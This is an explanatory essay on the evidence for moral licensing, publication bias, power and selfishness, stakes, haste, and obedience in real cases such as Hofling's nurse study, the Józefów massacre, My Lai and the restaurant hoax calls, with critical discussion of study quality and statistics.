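A study's power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real and of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For two equal groups and the conventional 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

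*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.68 ÷ *d*²

A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For a study to have an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, the real effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. The formula divides by the square of the effect size, so halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| True effect | People needed per group for 80% power | Power with 40 people per group |
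|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 37 | 82% |
| 0.31 | 163 | 28% |
| 0.13 | 928 | 9% |

If the true effect is 0.31, fewer than three in ten studies with the average sample size should detect it. So if most such studies in the literature report the effect, many that failed to detect it are probably missing.

The missing studies also distort the average. With 40 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.45 standard deviations to be significant. Suppose that the true effect is 0.31 and that journals publish only significant results in favour of licensing. The published effects will then average about 0.58, because studies that happened to find smaller differences go unpublished. If licensing does not exist at all, the few studies that get a significant result by chance will still average about 0.53. Someone who read only the published studies could hardly tell a true effect of 0.31 from no effect.

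Real journals are less strict than this, and Blanken and colleagues included unpublished studies, which tended to show smaller effects. But nobody can collect every unpublished study, so 0.31 is probably still too high.

### Correcting for the missing studies

*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) tried to estimate the size of that inflation. It used data from a meta-analysis that had found an average effect of 0.32, and identified several errors in them. In the worst case, the meta-analysis had entered an effect of about 0.5 twice. Both entries were above 3 because the original article had reported standard errors as standard deviations. After corrections, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

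They then used two methods to correct for publication bias. The first tests whether small studies find larger effects than big ones, as they will if small studies with weak results go unpublished. It fits a line through the results and extends the line to an imaginary study so large that it has no sampling error, which gave an effect of −0.05 (confidence interval −0.26 to 0.16). The second estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to appear in the data and adjusts the average accordingly, which gave 0.18 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29).

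The first method sometimes overcorrects. The second assumes a sharp cut-off at the usual significance level, but researchers in this field have also published results that narrowly missed significance as support for licensing. When Kuper and Bott tried looser cut-offs, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, the second estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. Both of their main results are compatible with effects between 0.06 and 0.16, including the 0.15 found in the large replication of Monin and Miller's experiment.

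### Later repetitions

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a more recent replication of Monin and Miller's work, was less successful. It repeated their second hiring experiment online with 932 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. When the choice concerned ethnicity, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants were excluded. When it concerned gender, the effect was between −0.38 and −0.50, meaning that people who had first been able to pick a woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards.

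Attitudes to hiring may have changed since 2001. In a review published with *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024), Štěpán Bahník suggests that participants used to feel they were choosing the best applicant despite her race or sex, and may now feel they are choosing her because of it. Participants in the new study picked the outstanding applicant more often when that applicant was black or female than when the applicant was a white man. Such a change in attitudes might explain why the first choice no longer works as a credential, but it would also mean the effect depends on the attitudes of a particular time and place.

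In a 2024 talk, *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues described repeating a random sample of licensing experiments, because a repeat of one famous experiment is little evidence about the rest of the literature. They identified about 110 experiments that could run online, and 22 doctoral students each repeated one, with 2.5 times the original number of participants and a publicly registered plan. They set one experiment aside because its materials had changed meaning over time, which left 25 findings to compare.

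| Result | Original studies | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8 per cent represents two findings, one only marginally significant. Even if the effect sizes in the repetitions were accurate, the typical original study had only an 11 per cent chance of detecting its effect. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that licensing may exist but be smaller than the original studies suggested, or that many of the original findings were false positives.

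### When one good act leads to another

Most meta-analyses of licensing left out studies whose researchers had not expected to find it. Ferguson and colleagues included them and pooled 217 effects from 31,242 participants. On average, a good deed made almost no difference to what people did next, but that average combined two opposite patterns.

Licensing appeared only when the second act was bad, such as cheating, with an average effect of 0.25. After correction for publication bias, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the second act was good, such as giving to charity, earlier good conduct had no reliable effect in most of the literature. The two licensing findings in the audit by Donnelly and colleagues also concerned dishonest or immoral acts, while the five consistency findings concerned charity and the environment.

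Moral consistency was strong, at 0.44, in studies of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request comes before a larger one. In one study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. These experiments are mostly older and smaller, and Ferguson and colleagues could not find unpublished ones, so 0.44 may be too high. People may also agree twice more because they find it hard to refuse than because they feel morally committed. Milgram used a similar sequence of growing demands, with his shock generator, to get people to do harm.

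A second meta-analysis in the same article found that people who had behaved badly were somewhat more likely to do something good afterwards. It found no reliable evidence that one bad act led to another. The pattern among Deutsch and Gerard's students, who gave way more readily after giving way once, is therefore not a general rule about moral conduct.

Nobody has a good explanation for when people will license themselves and when they will stay consistent. In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), Mullen and Monin proposed that people stay consistent when they think about their values in the abstract, and license themselves when they think concretely about what they have done. Ferguson and colleagues sorted studies in a similar way and found no significant difference between the groups.

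The researchers also tested the credits and credentials theories. If people spend credits, they should still avoid a flagrant wrong of the same kind as their good deed, because it would make them look like hypocrites. But when the researchers classed bad acts as flagrant and failures to do good as ambiguous, licensing did appear for flagrant wrongs of the same kind. Credentials should work best when the second act is ambiguous and of the same kind as the first, but in those cases people tended to behave consistently. When the researchers reclassified the bad acts by whether they had an innocent explanation, the average effects were close to zero in the tests of both theories. Only five effects then remained in the group where hypocrisy would be obvious, too few for a firm conclusion.

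The original hiring experiment is not much help in testing the credentials theory either. According to the theory, credentials change how people interpret their later choices. Ethan Meyers, a reviewer whose comments appear in *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023), pointed out that the experiment never measured how participants interpreted their second choice.

### Being watched

In *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, Rotella and Barclay (2020) did not find licensing among people working alone at a computer. They and two colleagues later tested whether the lack of an audience explained this result. They combined 115 experiments, which had 21,770 participants in total, and had two coders record whether anyone could see what participants did.

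The average licensing effect was 0.65 when participants answered directly to the experimenter or knew that others would see their responses, and 0.13 when nobody was watching. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and −0.01. The result for observed participants was about nine times as likely if licensing occurs when people are observed as if it does not, which Rotella and colleagues call moderate evidence.

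This suggests that licensing has more to do with reputation than with conscience. People know about their own good deeds even when nobody is watching, so if the effect came from feeling virtuous, it should also appear in private. If it comes from reputation, a good deed impresses others, and the person can then make less effort in front of them without losing their good opinion. Rotella and colleagues add that people need not plan this consciously.

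On this account, the control group in these experiments may have behaved unusually well, rather than the licensed group unusually badly. Both groups had an audience, but the control group had not yet done anything to impress it. People in the licensed group had already made a good impression, so they may have behaved much as they would have in private. To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment would also need groups that nobody watched.

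The figure of 0.65 rests on only 11 effects from 546 people, or about 25 per group in each study. A study of that size needs a difference of about 0.57 to reach significance, so a much smaller true effect combined with some selective publication could produce the same average. After correction, plausible values still ranged from zero to 0.79. Experiments with an audience may also have differed from the others in unrecorded ways, since the researchers did not randomly assign which studies had one.

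Individual experiments on how audiences affect licensing have had conflicting results. In Monin and Miller's third experiment, people with credentials were more willing to express a politically incorrect opinion even when the audience did not know about the credentials, so their reputation with that audience cannot explain the effect. Ferguson and colleagues describe one later experiment in which licensing occurred only when both acts were public, and another in which it occurred only when the second act was private.

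Donnelly and colleagues ran all the repetitions in their audit online, where licensing should be weak or absent if the reputation theory is right. The lack of an audience could therefore explain why an experiment originally done in person failed to repeat. It cannot explain why an experiment that first found licensing online failed to find it online again with a larger sample.

### Graver wrongs and longer records

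The bad acts in this research are mostly mild, such as giving less to charity, cheating for small sums or expressing a preference about an imaginary job applicant. In one of the more serious examples in the review by Blanken and colleagues, people who disclosed a conflict of interest then gave more corrupt advice. They may have expected the other person to make allowances after the warning. None of these experiments tested whether a good deed makes someone more willing to injure a person or hide a serious danger.

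The reputation theory gives some reason to expect that licensing would not extend to serious wrongs. Rotella and colleagues argue that a good reputation lets people behave slightly less well without seeming immoral, and they do not expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity. A serious wrong would destroy the reputation that was supposed to excuse it. Credentials might be more dangerous, because someone who trusts their own good character could fail to recognise a serious wrong, but the evidence for credentials is weak even for small wrongs.

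Most of this research also concerns a single good act shortly before the test. Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments that measured both acts in the same session, because anything people did in between could have affected the result. A small effect of one good deed over half an hour is very weak evidence about someone who has done careful work for ten years. Comparing group averages also cannot measure cross-situational consistency, which is how well a person's conduct in one situation predicts their conduct in another.

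## Power, high stakes and haste

Power over other people, large sums of money and a shortage of time can all work against a moral commitment, even without orders or a group to follow. However, the most famous study of power included a good deal of instruction.

### The Stanford and BBC prison studies

In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in Stanford University's psychology department and randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners. The guards treated the prisoners so badly that he ended the study after six days. He concluded that brutality came naturally to people who put on a guard's uniform and used the power that went with it. According to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, by 2007 he was using the study to explain corporate fraud, military torture and genocide.

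Zimbardo's conclusion depends on the guards having come up with the cruelty themselves, and he maintained that their only guidance was their own ideas of how guards behave. But Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, quote the briefing he gave them. He told the guards that they could make the prisoners bored and somewhat afraid, and that "we" were going to take away their individuality and leave them feeling powerless. Prison Legal News quotes a recording in which his assistant David Jaffe urged a guard to be more active, because every guard was going to be a "tough guard". It also quotes a participant who says that the distress he showed on the tapes was not very good acting.

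*Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) draws on the experiment's archive and interviews with 15 participants to argue that the experiment has little scientific value. Because the researchers coached the guards, the guards were partly doing what the researchers wanted, and the study cannot separate the effect of power from the effect of instructions. The guards might still have been cruel without coaching. However, not all of them became brutal, and one prisoner later told the guard who had tormented him most that he would not have produced such a "masterpiece" in the guard's place.

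Reicher and Haslam ran a prison study with the BBC, published in 2006, in which they also assigned men at random as guards or prisoners but took no part in running the prison. The men did not automatically conform to their roles. The prisoners came to see themselves as a group, challenged the guards' authority and replaced it with a more equal system. When that system disappointed people, a committed faction plotted to impose a much harsher hierarchy. Reicher and Haslam see this as evidence for their theory of engaged followership.

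Each study followed one group of men in one prison, so a few forceful personalities could have decided the outcome. The men in the BBC study also knew they would be on television, which gave the guards a reason to restrain themselves. The BBC result refutes the idea that a guard's role inevitably makes people cruel, but neither study can show how much difference power usually makes.

### Power over other people's pay

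A better test randomly gives some people more power than others and compares them. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), using a version of the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the others have to accept the result. They randomly chose 162 leaders from 478 students at a Swiss business school and gave each leader either one or three anonymous followers in the same room.

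By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points, which the researchers converted into money, and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or take an extra 50 points and lower the follower's pay by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total. Both selfish options left the group with less money overall.

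| Followers | Options | Most the leader could gain | Resulting loss per follower | Estimated share of leaders who chose selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 points | 60 points | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 50 points | 20 points | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 150 points | 180 points | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 150 points | 60 points | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues define power as having more people to affect and more ways of affecting them. Both kinds of power made leaders more selfish, but each result has another possible explanation. The researchers kept the total loss the same when they added followers, so leaders with three followers may have been more selfish because they did only a third as much harm to each one. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, so it increased temptation as well as power.

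The second experiment tested whether power makes people break standards they have just endorsed. Before choosing 168 leaders, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and the researchers told the participants this result. Each leader then made fifteen decisions, starting with one follower and three options. After five decisions, 72 leaders received two more followers, and after ten they also received the very selfish option. The other 96 continued as before.

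Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 81 per cent of those who gained power chose selfishly at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53 per cent of those who did not gain power. So even with a single follower, more than half of the leaders did something they had recently said a responsible leader would not do.

The estimated chance that a leader would be selfish in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent with the extra followers, an increase just short of statistical significance, and then to 39 per cent with the extra option. It stayed at around 14 per cent among the other leaders. Most of the increase came when the possible reward tripled, so temptation may explain it better than power over people does.

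Leaders who scored higher on a personality test of honesty were less selfish at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone. The men averaged more than five times as much testosterone as the women, so its influence is hard to separate from that of sex, even though the analysis adjusted for sex.

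The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a later experiment with 206 people that also looked at testosterone. The researchers told everyone that they had earned the best leadership score, then told half of them that they would be the "boss" of a group task and control the rewards. They concluded that power corrupts people by making them more narcissistic. This supports the general idea that power corrupts, but the experiment is not a replication of the pay experiments because it used a different task.

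### Larger sums of money

If a larger reward made the Swiss leaders more selfish, people might also share less when there is more money to divide. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 results from 3,233 participants who played for real money. Some played the dictator game and others the ultimatum game, in which the second person can reject an offer and leave both with nothing.

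Larger stakes made almost no difference to the share people offered in the ultimatum game (effect size 0.02). In the dictator game, where people could keep everything without penalty, they gave a slightly smaller share when the stakes were higher (effect size 0.14, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27). People in this game give away about 28 per cent on average, so even with a slightly smaller share, someone dividing $100 gives up far more money than someone dividing $10.

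Most of the "high" stakes were modest. The median was $100 in the ultimatum game and only $20 in the dictator game. Dictator games with a bigger gap between the low and high stakes tended to find bigger effects, and Larney and colleagues fitted a line to this trend:

*d* = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake ÷ low stake)

If one stake is 100 times the other, the logarithm is 2 and the predicted effect is 0.44, close to medium by Cohen's standard. But the trend is uncertain. It is significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility of a trend in the opposite direction. The only dictator games with a hundredfold gap were two versions of one experiment, with 45 people in each. The effect was very large in one version, at 1.10, and −0.10 in the other.

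High stakes have a clearer effect on the person who receives an offer in the ultimatum game. When the sums are small, many people reject unfair offers, giving up money to uphold a standard of fairness. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen and colleagues ran the game in north-east India with stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, about 200 days' wages. As the stakes rose, rejections of equally unfair offers fell towards zero.

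More money can also make people behave better. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, police stations and similar places in 40 countries. The assistant told an employee he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held money worth $13.45.

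Employees contacted the owner about 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. The rate in these countries rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger one. Neither the general public nor professional economists predicted this increase.

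The wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98 per cent of the money, so employees were not just reporting the wallets and keeping the cash. Security cameras and the presence of other people did not explain the result either. Removing the key, which was valuable only to the owner, lowered the reporting rate by about nine percentage points, so some employees evidently cared about the owner's loss. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that employees returned the fuller wallets partly to avoid seeing themselves as thieves.

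The comparison between wallets is more reliable than the comparison between countries. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023 and found a similar email rate, but people had kept more of the wallets safe for their owners than Cohn and colleagues' measure suggested. Dealing with lost property may also have been part of the employees' job, and some might have behaved differently if they had been alone when they found the wallet in the street.

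The findings from the wallet and pay experiments need not conflict. An employee who pockets $94 from a lost wallet is obviously stealing. A student who picks "Option 4" in a game is using a power the researchers gave him, and can more easily avoid thinking of it as taking other people's money.

### Haste

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) based an experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past an injured man before a third traveller stops to help. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and record it in the building next door. Some were to speak about the parable and others about careers for seminary students. An assistant told some students that they were late, others that they should go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed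 a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

| What the assistant told the student | Students who offered help |
|---|---|
| He had time to spare | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| He should go straight over | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| He was late | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Haste had a statistically significant effect, but the sample was small, and a mistake in the random assignment put more than half of the 40 students in the middle group. The true rate of helping could plausibly be from about 31 to 86 per cent for students with time to spare, and from 2 to 40 per cent for those who were late. If one more late student had helped, the difference between these two groups would no longer have been significant on an exact test.

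The study is famous for the irony that some students hurried past a man in distress on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan. A few even stepped over him. But 53 per cent of the students who were going to talk about the parable offered help, compared with 29 per cent of those with the other topic. This difference was not significant, but with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not show that thinking about the parable made no difference.

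Being late seems to have affected students in different ways. Almost all of those in a hurry recalled afterwards that the man might have needed help, but some said they had not thought so as they passed. These students had misjudged the situation rather than failed to act on their judgement. Others arrived agitated, apparently because they had noticed and decided not to stop. Darley and Batson attribute that decision to conflict rather than callousness, because the experimenter was also relying on the student's help. The assistant's remark combined time pressure with an obligation to someone else, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

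Research on acute stress has larger samples, but stress is not the same as haste. Researchers may induce stress by having people put their hands in ice water or give a speech to unresponsive judges, neither of which makes them late for anything. According to a University of Vienna summary, *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (2022), a meta-analysis by Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, covers 23 studies with 2,197 participants. The average effect of stress on generous or cooperative behaviour in economic games was −0.06, too small to show whether stress makes people more or less generous.

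An average near zero could result from opposite effects in different situations, and later experiments give some reason to think it does. In *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, 46 stressed people were less willing than 45 others to make an effort for someone else, although reviewers had concerns about the sampling. Scimex's *When under stress we may be more likely to help a victim* describes an experiment in which people who had held their hands in ice water became more willing to help the victim of an injustice and less willing to punish the offender.

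Who receives the help may matter too. Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues, in *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors* (2026), put 121 young adults through a stressful speech and arithmetic test. Afterwards, the young adults shared more with other participants than with the judges who had tested them. But everyone in the study took the test, and people might favour their peers over judges even when calm.

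### The distance from laboratory stakes to real ones

The wallet result is the most secure of these findings because it comes from thousands of observations and appeared in nearly every country studied. The small effect of stakes on sharing is also fairly well established for everyday sums. Power probably makes people more selfish, but the best evidence comes from students in games where power also brought greater temptation. The seminary experiment at most suggests that haste has an effect, and acute stress has no consistent effect.

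The stakes in these experiments were all far below those of a war, a company's survival or a state's security. The fullest wallet held $94, and the highest-paid Swiss leader earned $98. Even 200 days' wages, a huge sum to the players, was a windfall, so losing it would have left them no poorer than before. Extrapolating the line fitted by Larney and colleagues gives an effect of 1.4 if the stake rises from $10 to $10 million. But the stakes in their dictator games differed by a hundredfold at most, and the line must fail at some point because nobody can give away less than nothing.

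Very high stakes may also change how a wrong act looks to the person doing it. A manager who hides a dangerous defect to save a failing company may gain little herself and believe she is protecting her employees' jobs. People seem to have returned the wallets partly because they did not want to feel like thieves, but that reluctance might not restrain her at all. She is more like the seminary students who walked past a sick man because someone else was relying on them.

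## Records of real emergencies, workplaces and wars

Researchers cannot stage a massacre or a medical emergency with a real patient, but people face orders and group pressure in such situations, and some of them leave records. Unlike laboratory counts, these records can leave out people who resisted. Suppose that a hundred nurses receive a dangerous order, ninety refuse and ten obey. If the hospital investigates only the cases that harmed a patient, its files will contain only nurses who obeyed. To calculate the rate of obedience, a researcher needs to know how many people faced the same pressure, including those who quietly refused.

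### Nurses and dangerous orders

In 1966, Charles Hofling and his colleagues avoided this problem by giving the dangerous order themselves. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. None of them had met him or knew about the study. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The drug was a sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient received it.

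Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, although hospital rules forbade telephone orders and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Afterwards, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Few of them obeyed in the stricter sense of acting against their own values. Some failed to check the dose, as people who supervise automated decisions also do, and others trusted the doctor's expertise. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if anyone refused, so staff routinely broke the rule against such orders.

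In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose, but only two prepared the dose. The samples in this study and Hofling's earlier one are small, but the difference between their results is too large to be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of nurses who complied runs from 77 to nearly 100 per cent in Hofling's study and from 1 to 35 per cent in Rank and Jacobson's.

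Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once. The caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which was familiar to them, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. The familiar drug alone might account for much of the difference. A nurse who knows the normal dose of Valium will notice an overdose, whereas half of Hofling's compliant nurses had not noticed that the dose was too high. Consulting colleagues may also have helped, but the study cannot show how much.

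*A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* describes nurses who usually check doctors' orders in pairs, which takes time, but fall back on routine when the ward is busy. They also tend to hide their mistakes to protect their jobs and reputations, so a hospital's own error reports will miss many of the wrong orders that nurses carried out. The reports will also miss most of the wrong orders that nurses refused.

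Having colleagues in the room does not guarantee that anyone will object. In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) observed 48 hospital teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician ordered a drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong route. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams were less likely to follow it if they challenged him well, and more likely to if he behaved more hierarchically. However, the researchers did not assign his manner at random, and the share of teams that followed the order also differed between hospitals. The teams knew that no infant was in danger, which may have made them more willing to let a mistake pass.

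*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether students would challenge a senior anaesthesiologist, played by one of several actors, who repeatedly failed to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. According to Simply Psychology, 38 of the 59 students challenged him directly. Students with a heavier mental load challenged him more often, which the researchers had not expected. Some of the actors were dismissive rather than authoritative, which may have made them easier to challenge.

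### Street conflicts on camera

Bystanders to a street fight have no superior telling them to stay out, but they risk injury if they step in. Psychologists became interested in bystanders after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 people supposedly watched without helping, though later research has questioned that account. In experiments after the murder, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that a person is less likely to help when other people are present.

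The victim of an attack cares whether anyone at all will help. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied this in *Would I be Helped?* (2019), using surveillance footage from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Camera operators had instructions to record every public conflict, from animated disagreements to serious violence. From 1,225 clips, the researchers kept 219 that were clear enough to analyse and showed a conflict that began before police arrived. They counted people as intervening if they tried to calm or block the aggressor, pulled someone away, or comforted or helped the victim.

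At least one person intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three cities. But this does not mean that nine bystanders in ten stepped in. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, which is less than a quarter of them. A crowd can be fairly safe for a victim even if most of its members do nothing. If 16 people decide independently and each has only a 14 per cent chance of helping, the chance that at least one will help is:

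1 − 0.86¹⁶ ≈ 0.91

The calculation assumes that bystanders decide independently, which real bystanders do not, but it shows how both findings can be true. The odds that somebody would intervene rose by about 10 per cent with each extra bystander, even if each individual felt less responsible.

Philpot and colleagues defined bystanders as everyone except the two people who started the conflict, so the term included their friends as well as strangers. The cameras covered areas full of bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. Operators may also have missed fights that ended within seconds, and a longer conflict gives people more time to step in. But the clips had no sound, so the researchers could not count anyone who only shouted at the attacker to stop.

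Earlier studies found lower rates. Somebody tried to mediate in 11 per cent of assaults in one set of official case files from 1983, and intervened in 74 per cent of those in a more recent set of police files. Observers in bars recorded attempts to calm things down in 26 to 40 per cent of incidents. Philpot and colleagues think these methods missed many interventions. Case files also leave out most quarrels that a bystander ended before anyone called the police, so they probably understate how often bystanders intervene.

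### The policemen at Józefów

*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) examines a case in which people could refuse to kill but most did not refuse. Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a unit of about 500 men from Hamburg, most of them too old for front-line service. Their average age was 39, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. On 13 July 1942, they had orders to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and elderly people in the Polish village of Józefów.

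Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he explained the task. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. One man came forward, and his captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to hold his tongue. Ten or twelve more men then stepped out. They handed in their rifles and waited for other work.

More men avoided the shooting later in the day. Several asked their first sergeant for another job and went on guard duty, though a captain refused others who asked him. Some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. One man stopped after shooting an old woman, and another asked to be excused when he learned that his second victim was a mother from the German city of Kassel. Some deliberately shot past their victims until officers released them. But when a sergeant repeated the offer to his own men, nobody accepted it, and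 most of the men assigned to the shooting continued until the end.

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), his book on the battalion, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers. In a battalion of 500, that would be 50 to 100 men, many more than the dozen or so who stepped out in front of everyone. This fits the theory that people obey out of fear of confrontation. The theory explains less well why the other 80 per cent or more became killers, since they also had chances to withdraw discreetly.

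Gradual escalation, another explanation of Milgram's results, does not explain the massacre at Józefów well, because the battalion's first major action was to shoot people at point-blank range. It may help to explain what came later, since the men who had shot all day at Józefów found the battalion's subsequent killings and deportations much easier.

The consequences of refusing were fairly mild. A reserve lieutenant who had objected the day before the massacre was later recalled to Hamburg and promoted. Another man received extra guard duty and no promotion, and one vengeful officer put a man on a firing squad because he had not yet shot anyone. Smeulers (2020), in *Milgram Revisited*, accepts that possibly no SS officer was shot for refusing to kill Jews, but points out that men at the time may have believed they would be. She cites Klaus Hornig, who refused to carry out such an order and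 was sentenced to two and a half years in prison. He was charged with undermining morale by telling his men that shooting prisoners of war was illegal, so the court seems to have punished him for influencing others as well as for refusing.

The men's explanations come from criminal investigations and trials in the 1960s and early 1970s, in which prosecutors questioned 210 former members of the battalion. Most said they had had no choice. When prosecutors confronted them with other men's accounts of Trapp's offer, they said they had not heard it or could not remember it. A few admitted they had stayed because they were cowards or did not want to look like cowards. Two who refused said they had businesses at home and did not need a police career.

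Career advancement does not explain participation in every case. *Nurses and subordination*, a historical study of nurses who gave aversion therapy for "sexual deviations", finds that most of them had no promotion to gain by taking part.

Daniel Goldhagen, another historian of the battalion, rejected Browning's explanation. According to Frydel's summary of the dispute in *Ordinary Men?*, Goldhagen thought the policemen's only motive was a deep-seated German antisemitism that aimed to eliminate the Jews. If he was right, these men had no commitment against killing Jews, so Józefów is not a case of people giving way under pressure. The policemen drank heavily, some were sick, and even decades later they could not hide their horror. This distress does not settle the matter, because people can feel physical disgust at a killing they think is justified. Smeulers notes that scholars disagree about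 whether the men's disgust was physical or moral.

Most of the men avoided shooting infants that morning, despite their orders, and many were bitter about what they had been asked to do, which suggests that antisemitism was not their only motive. It may still have mattered by making shooting Jews seem permissible to men who would have refused to shoot other civilians. Prosecutors hardly asked about antisemitism and the men hardly mentioned it. Browning concedes that this silence could mean either that it did not matter or that it mattered too much to discuss. Later historians have tried to combine ideological and situational explanations. Smeulers adds that some perpetrators adopt an ideology only after they have killed, to justify what they did.

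Browning knows of no other case in which a commander so openly invited his men not to take part in a killing. That makes the battalion unusually informative, but it also means its refusal rate may not apply to other units. Historians know far more about this battalion than about most because prosecutors investigated it. Prosecutors would have had much less reason to question a unit that had managed to avoid orders to kill.

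### The helicopter crew at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air and landed between the soldiers and a group of surviving villagers. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly the group to safety and reported the killings to his superiors.

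Thompson's circumstances may have made it easier for him to act than it was for the soldiers on the ground. He belonged to another unit, had received no order to shoot the villagers and had not taken part in killing them. His two crewmates also supported him. His decision was still brave, and other people in his position might have flown on. Because the case involves only one crew, it cannot show how common such courage is.

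My Lai also shows how easily a refusal can disappear from the record. The Army concealed the massacre for more than a year, and if it had stayed secret, few people would ever have heard of Thompson. The Army gave him a medal soon after the killings, but the citation falsely described a rescue from crossfire. The crew received no medals for what they had really done until 1998.

### Hoax calls to restaurants

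For about a decade until 2004, someone posing as a police officer called fast-food restaurants in the United States. He told managers that an employee was suspected of theft and persuaded them to strip-search her. Investigators learned of more than 70 such incidents. In one incident in Mount Washington, Kentucky, an assistant manager kept an 18-year-old employee in an office for hours. She then asked her fiancé to stand guard, and he sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions. The hoax ended when a maintenance worker refused to take the fiancé's place and the assistant manager called her own boss.

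In these incidents, as in Hofling's experiment, an unknown telephone caller made a plausible claim to authority and gave an urgent reason. The harm was much greater, and the victim was in plain sight. Unlike in Hofling's experiment, nobody counted the calls that failed, and a manager who hung up after a minute had little reason to tell the police. If the caller tried ten restaurants for every one that complied, nine managers in ten refused him. The hoaxes prove that some ordinary managers will do this to an employee, but they don't show whether most would.

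### Training people to challenge a superior

Airlines began training crews to speak up after accidents such as the collision at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. A captain had started his take-off without clearance and dismissed his flight engineer's question about whether the runway was clear. Flying has since become much safer, but aircraft and air traffic control have improved too, so accident rates cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the training. Some police departments teach officers to stop a colleague who is using too much force, and the effect of this training is hard to measure for the same reason, because a department that adopts it is probably also changing its rules and supervision.

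Simulations are a more controlled test because every trainee faces the same mistake. *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* reports on a trial of respiratory therapy students from two schools that were teaching them to speak up for patients. The course taught them to say first that they were concerned, then that they were uncomfortable, and then that there was a safety issue. In the first simulation, 37 of 50 students successfully challenged an anaesthetist. The other 13 did not, even though they had recently been taught what to say. The trial cannot show how many would have spoken up without the course, because the control group took it too and missed only some additional practice.

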